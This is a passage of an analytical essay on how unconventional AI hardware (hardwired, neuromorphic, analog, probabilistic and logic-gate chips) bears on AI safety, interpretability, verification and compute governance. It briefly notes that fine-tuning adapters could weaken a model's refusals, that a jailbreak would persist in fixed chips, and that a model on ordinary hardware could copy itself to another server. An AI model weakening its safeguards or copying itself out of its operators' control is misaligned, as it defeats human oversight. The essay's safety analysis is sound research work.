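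Taalas rounded the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits to fit it on one chip, and acknowledges that this lowered the quality of the answers. It plans to use 4-bit weights on its next chip, HC2, which is meant for a frontier model. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the company's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

Fixed weights should make tampering harder. Someone who breaks into the server can't retrain the model or swap it for another, and an auditor can expect every chip from the same production run to contain the same network. These benefits are inferences from the design, which Taalas markets for its speed and efficiency.

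The protection has a gap, because the HC1 still accepts fine-tuning adapters, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports. A typical adapter adds a small correction to a layer:

output = W x + B A x

W is the fixed weight matrix, and A and B are thin matrices that the user can change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a width of 16, A and B together have 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many as W. An adapter that can teach the model a new style can probably also weaken its refusals, so an operator who wants protection from tampering would have to lock the adapters too. Llama's weights are public, so anyone can also modify a copy and run it on a GPU.

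The drawback is that nobody can patch the fixed part. A new model needs new chips, although Electronics For You's *New ASIC Chip Embeds AI Models Directly Into Hardware* reports that Taalas has to change only two metal layers, which takes about two months. The operator then has to replace the hardware. Llama 3.1 was about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared. If someone finds a prompt that reliably defeats the model's safety training, the operator can add filters or an adapter, but the weakness stays in the chip.

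A network that never changes also suits formal verification, because a proof about its weights would stay valid for the life of the chip. Today's verifiers can only handle networks with far fewer than 8 billion weights. A small fixed network with a narrow task, such as aircraft collision avoidance, would be a more realistic candidate.

### Low precision, scarce memory and ordinary processors

All these makers have moved towards numbers of 4 bits or fewer to save memory and energy. There is little reason to expect this to make models easier to interpret. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, but the network has as many connections as before, and superposition comes from concepts sharing neurons rather than from finely graded weights.

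Memory shortages could matter more. In June, AMD (2026) called memory a critical constraint across cloud and business computing. Several of the more readable designs, such as Mixture of Wide Experts, need extra memory, so a shortage puts them at a disadvantage.

On paper, the LPX chip suits extreme weight sparsity. Suppose 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the chip stores each nonzero weight as a 16-bit value with a 16-bit position. A thousand weights then take 4 bytes, compared with 500 bytes in a dense 4-bit matrix. One chip could hold about 125 million nonzero weights, more than the tens of millions at which researchers now struggle to keep sparse models interpretable. The positions of the zeros are also known before the model runs, so a compiler might be able to plan the scattered memory reads in advance. This is speculative, because the LPX processes data in fixed blocks of 320 bytes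 and nobody has published a test of such a model on it.

AI agents are also raising demand for ordinary processors, which run the programs and tools that the agents call. Vahdat reports that Google doubled the number of these processors in each 8i server. All About Circuits describes a Google service that runs agent-written code on the company's own processors, in short-lived, isolated environments.

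Proof checkers and SAT solvers run well on the same machines, so an agent could call one without new hardware. But Google added the processors to prepare data and coordinate work, and processor time seldom limited these tools. Even the Riemann proof took only minutes to check. The extra processors make it easier to use symbolic tools alongside a neural network, but someone still has to write the specification.

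## Analog, neuromorphic and other hardware not built for matrices

The new inference chips all run ordinary neural networks with digital arithmetic. Some research groups are building machines that compute with pulses, electric currents, random noise or simple logic gates, and each of these would favour somewhat different AI methods. None yet runs a whole language model close to the size of the leading ones. Much of the evidence for their efficiency comes from estimates, and most of what follows about safety is inferred from how the machines work.

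### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip imitates the way nerve cells signal. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a short message, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that isn't spiking creates almost no work for the chip. The chip stores each weight close to the neuron that uses it, so it can skip zeros wherever they occur.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives the capacity of Intel's Loihi 2 chip as a million neurons and 120 million connections. Intel's largest system combines 1,152 of these chips, enough in theory for about 138 billion connections. China's Darwin Monkey has 100 billion connections and draws about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as three H100s.

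The language models that researchers have tried on such chips are far smaller. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a recurrent model with 370 million weights. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a fixed scale, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, then trained the model further so that small values inside it became zero. They projected the gain from the earlier Loihi figures:

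speedup = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2ρ) × 1 / r

Here ρ is the share of values that the chips still send to one another, and r is the share of multiply-and-add steps that remain. With ρ at 0.67 and r at 0.20, the speedup is about 5.4. The table gives speeds for writing text at a length of 8,000 tokens.

| Model and chip | Tokens a second | Millijoules per token | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | Preliminary estimate |
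| The same with sparse activity, Loihi 2 | 224.1 | 75 | Projection |
| Qwen2, 500 million weights, Nvidia Jetson | 15.4 | 839 | Measurement |
| Transformer, 370 million weights, H100 | 21.3 | 6,800 | Measurement |

The H100 result is a poor measure of what the chip can do. A model of this size takes up 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits, so by the roofline rule the chip could read all the weights about 4,500 times a second. The program reached half a percent of that rate, and it served only one request at a time.

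Richter and colleagues also advertise a 37-fold gain over the Jetson, a small module for robots and other devices, but that figure is for reading a 500-token prompt. At 8,000 tokens the gain shrinks to 6-fold, and the H100 reads more than twice as fast as the sparse model is projected to. The Loihi model also averaged only 39.6 percent on six language tests, compared with 51.1 percent for Qwen2, and the added sparsity lowered its scores a little further.

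Claims about spiking networks in general deserve similar caution. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on large spiking models and found that none had measured energy on a neuromorphic chip. Most had counted additions and multiplied by the energy of one addition. But the chip also has to fetch a weight for each spike, which uses about 26 times as much energy as the addition. Oh and Lee estimate that three published spiking transformers would use at least 10 to 26 times the energy their developers reported. Their tool is also a simulator, and its energy estimate for one real Loihi 2 workload was 11 to 22 times too low.

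The largest spiking language models run on GPUs. The *SpikingBrain* (2025) project trained two models, the larger with 76 billion weights, on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. According to *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026), the biggest tests of the 2026 version also used data-centre GPUs. Speed records on other tasks don't carry over to language. The chip described in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026), for example, is for modelling brain structures.

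These chips could help with safety by running weight-sparse models efficiently, and one Loihi 2 chip can hold the largest such models that researchers can keep readable. But most of the extra compute these models need goes into training, and the Loihi experiments used GPUs for that step.

Neuromorphic chips also suit recurrent networks, including the nonlinear kind that GPUs can't easily train in parallel. (The model on Loihi 2 is linear.) The difficulty of training nonlinear recurrent networks on GPUs happens to help keep AI reasoning readable, and a neuromorphic chip that could train large models would remove that difficulty.

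### Analog in-memory computing

An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a device, meaning how easily current flows through it. Each input is a voltage. The current through a device equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. If voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts reach devices with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1 microamps. A grid of these devices multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix in one step, without moving the weights.

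Like GPUs, analog chips are built to multiply matrices, but they use analog rather than digital circuits to do it. They would suit much the same large dense networks, as long as the weights stay fixed. Designers usually use digital circuits for attention, because both of the matrices it multiplies change with every input.

The drawback is noise. Devices never take exactly the intended conductance, their conductance drifts over time, and each reading varies slightly. More precise circuits are possible, but Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) say in *Analog Foundation Models* that the power and chip area required grow exponentially with precision. The group, mostly at IBM, instead retrained language models to tolerate noise. With simulated chip noise, the retrained models, which had up to about 4 billion weights, did about as well as digital ones with 4-bit weights.

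Tests on real analog chips began with much smaller models. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a 2023 test of a speech model with 45 million weights. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin and Rasch report that a transformer with 7.1 million weights had an average accuracy 1.8 percent below the digital version's.

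*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) ran models with up to 8 billion weights on a cluster of 16 analog chips. The chips did the multiplications by fixed weights, and digital hardware did the rest. The paper compared Llama 3, which writes one token at a time, with LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts from a masked text and fills it in over several rounds. Both were scored on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

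| Model | Rounds | Digital | With analog chips | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | – | 74.8% | 51.2% | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 |
| LLaDA 8B | 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 |
| LLaDA 8B | 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 |

Llama fixes each token as it generates it, so one wrong word affects everything after it. LLaDA can fill in the most probable words first and leave the others until it has more context. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation on a small diffusion model by forcing it to fix a token early or late. When they fixed the token in round 8 instead of round 0, the share of later tokens that changed fell from 83.5 to 26.5 percent.

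This could become a small hardware lottery, since noisy chips would favour diffusion over the method that now dominates. But the hardware isn't ready for either model. The noise level in the test was 0.15, and Feng and colleagues' provisional limits for keeping the loss within 2 percent are 0.03 for Llama and 0.09 for LLaDA.

A shift to diffusion models would raise the same questions about readable reasoning as DiffusionGemma does.

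### Chips that sample

Probabilistic chips put noise to use. Their basic unit, the p-bit, keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and the signals from its neighbours set the odds:

probability of 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−I))

where I is the weighted sum of those signals. With I = 0 the p-bit is 1 half the time, and with I = 2 about 88 percent of the time. A network of p-bits settles into likely combinations more often than unlikely ones. As *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) explains, if the user holds some of the bits fixed, the device samples likely values for the others. Thermodynamic computers are close relatives, and some use quantities that vary continuously instead of bits.

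Such hardware would favour models that generate by sampling, including diffusion models. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a device whose natural motion turns noise into a picture, so no digital network has to simulate the process.

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes the best recent machine. It searched for low-energy arrangements of a million interacting bits and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. It runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire, so purpose-built chips should do better.

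Theoretical estimates of the energy savings are far larger. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* cites simulations in which such devices need at most a ten-thousandth of a GPU's energy, but its own demonstrations ran in software. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that recognising a handwritten digit would take less than a ten-millionth of the energy used by digital hardware. It assumes a digital energy use equivalent to about 20,000 multiply-and-add steps, while a language model with 31 billion weights needs about 31 billion steps for every token.

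There is little reason to expect these machines to be easier to inspect. A long series of random updates is a long calculation with no readable intermediate steps. Tests would also be harder to repeat exactly, because physical noise doesn't repeat, whereas a digital program can reuse the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers.

### Networks of logic gates

The case for greater safety is strongest for logic-gate networks. Each neuron is a gate, such as AND or OR, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. During training, the network uses smooth versions of the gates, such as a × b for AND and a + b − a × b for OR, and learns which of the 16 possible gates to use for each neuron. The finished network contains no multiplications and runs very fast on an FPGA.

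In 2024, Felix Petersen and colleagues reached 86.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a network of 61 million logic gates. Ordinary networks still score higher, and the gap is much larger in language. A 2025 recurrent version scored 5 on an English–German translation test on which the original transformer scored over 28 in 2017.

A SAT solver can read such a network directly. If gate c is the AND of a and b, three clauses describe it completely:

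- c is false or a is true.
- c is false or b is true.
- c is true, or a is false, or b is false.

In 2025, Kresse and colleagues used this kind of encoding to check robustness and fairness in logic-gate networks on five small datasets. Gates don't round numbers, so the proof covers the same function the chip runs.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and people can't follow 61 million gates any better than they could follow XCON's rules, even though each gate is simple. Logic gates are realistic for small controllers with a clear specification, where they are a rare example of a design that is both fast on existing hardware and easier to verify.

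### Mortal computation

Today's analog chips try to reproduce a digital master copy of the weights. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, suggested a more radical option in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm. In what he called mortal computation, each device would learn for itself, using whatever its own imprecise parts happened to do. A digital model's knowledge survives the failure of any one machine because the same weights work on every suitable chip, but this takes extra energy because each transistor has to act as a clean on-off switch. A device that learned for itself could be cheap and use very little power, but its weights would be useless anywhere else and would be lost when it failed.

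Backpropagation needs an exact description of what the network computed, which nobody would have for this kind of analog device. In Hinton's alternative, each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. It worked on small problems, though it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and its results were slightly worse. Transferring what an old device had learned to a new one would require training the new device on examples of the old one's outputs.

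Safety researchers would lose much of what they rely on if models ran on mortal devices, where the learned model can't be separated from its hardware. Today they copy a model, change one weight or neuron, and run the same input again, often thousands of times. With a mortal device they would need the machine itself, and their findings would apply only to that machine. But a thief couldn't steal the model by copying a file, and the model couldn't copy itself to another server.

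Existing analog chips already have a mild form of the problem. Büchel and colleagues note that the noise "varies across chips", so each chip runs a slightly different network. Rahman and Qian's *Attention Under Attack* found that the noise distorts attention, and that the steps that determine what a token attends to are among the most sensitive. A circuit found in the digital master copy of the network may therefore work differently on some chips.

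Manufacturers could test a random sample of chips. If all 300 chips in a sample pass, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of chips from the same process would fail, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would have to repeat the test as the chips aged.

Fully mortal models seem unlikely to win at large scale. Hinton himself argued in 2023 that digital models have a great advantage because identical copies can each learn something different and then share their weight changes. A company with millions of customers also wants to train a model once rather than separately for each device.

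### SLIDE and what became of it

Better algorithms on familiar hardware can also change which chip is fastest. *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) trained a large network for recommending products in one hour on an ordinary 44-core processor. The same network took 3.5 hours to reach the same accuracy on an Nvidia V100, then the leading GPU.

SLIDE saves work by calculating only the neurons likely to respond strongly. It sorts neurons into tables with a hash function, which tends to put similar lists of numbers in the same slot. For each input, it looks up the matching slots and ignores all other neurons. If a neuron matches the input on one hash with probability p, and SLIDE uses L tables with K hashes each, the chance of finding that neuron is

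1 − (1 − p^K)^L

With K = 5 and L = 10, the lookup retrieves a neuron with p = 0.9 almost every time and one with p = 0.3 only 2.4 percent of the time. If 1 percent of the neurons in each layer are active, training has to update only about one weight in 10,000. The lookups read from scattered places in memory, which a CPU handles better than a GPU.

A later version of SLIDE, developed with Intel, was up to seven times as fast as the V100 GPU. One of SLIDE's developers, Anshumali Shrivastava, co-founded a company, ThirdAI, which reported training a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs. But the method never spread widely. It worked best on fully connected networks with very large layers, it needed a hash function that suited the data, and the test machine wasn't cheaper than the GPU. Meanwhile, the field moved to transformers, and GPUs improved. The tensor cores in the later H100 are about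 eight times as fast as the V100's.

Shrivastava and Beidi Chen, SLIDE's lead author, later helped apply the idea to GPUs, the hardware that won. The 2023 paper *Deja Vu*, which they co-wrote, describes a way to predict which parts of a language model a GPU can skip for each input.

### Rules that count GPUs

Governments can monitor frontier AI partly through its chips, because large GPU clusters are hard to hide and only a few companies make the parts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US export rules from 2023 rate chips by operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

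Both measures assume that developers need a great deal of digital arithmetic. A method like SLIDE could train a capable model with far fewer operations, on processors that anyone can buy second-hand. It isn't obvious what counts as an operation on an analog chip, because currents add together in the wires. Monitoring electricity use might not help either, if the new hardware uses very little.

Feng and colleagues, in Beijing and Hong Kong, used analog chips made with a 28-nanometre process, which is well over a decade behind the leading edge. If chips like that could run frontier models, controls on advanced chipmaking would be much less effective.

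That is still a long way off. None of these machines has trained a large language model, and the analog cluster ran an 8-billion-weight model badly. For now, regulators mostly need to avoid writing rules that cover only GPUs. They could require reports from any large computing site and base some thresholds on what a model can do, which doesn't depend on the hardware.

### Could anyone steer this on purpose?

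Hooker puts a new chip at two to three years and $30–80 million, which a government or a large foundation could afford. But that assumes an existing manufacturing process. She also cites $7 billion for a factory in 2017, and 10 to 20 years for hardware that uses new materials, which would include some analog designs. Work on logic-gate networks and p-bits can start on FPGAs already on sale, although she warns that programming FPGAs is slow and painful.

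Hooker wants sustained public and private funding for hardware without an immediate market. She mentions a $1.5 billion American programme and a $47 billion Chinese fund, and thinks even sums like these may be too small. In the meantime, she recommends better software, including languages that work across different chips, and tools that show researchers how their algorithms perform on each.

An article by engineers in Computer Architecture Today suggests that universities should lead work on unusual machines while industry supplies money and scale. It also proposes using AI to search for chips and algorithms that suit each other. By its test, an existing accelerator is too specialised if it can't adapt to new methods as they appear.

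Britain's ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, also has a £42 million programme called Scaling Compute. The programme aims to cut the hardware cost of AI by a factor of more than a thousand, and supports several unconventional approaches.

One objection is that cheaper AI of any kind speeds up capabilities. If ARIA's programme succeeds, a company with a fixed budget could train a model with a thousand times as much computation. Safety researchers would get cheaper experiments too, but readable designs wouldn't necessarily become more competitive. Suppose a weight-sparse model costs 100 times as much to train as a dense one. If new hardware makes both a thousand times cheaper, the sparse model still costs 100 times as much as the dense one, and a company competing with others has the same reason to choose the dense one.

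Anyone funding hardware for safety should therefore look at relative costs. Analog chips do poorly because they mainly make existing dense networks cheaper. Software for training very sparse models on GPUs looks better, and so do logic-gate chips for small controllers that need a proof. Both would probably cost less than a new chip. But faster sparse training could also help companies build stronger models that nobody has tried to make readable, so a funder would have to check that the savings depend on the features that make a model easier to inspect.
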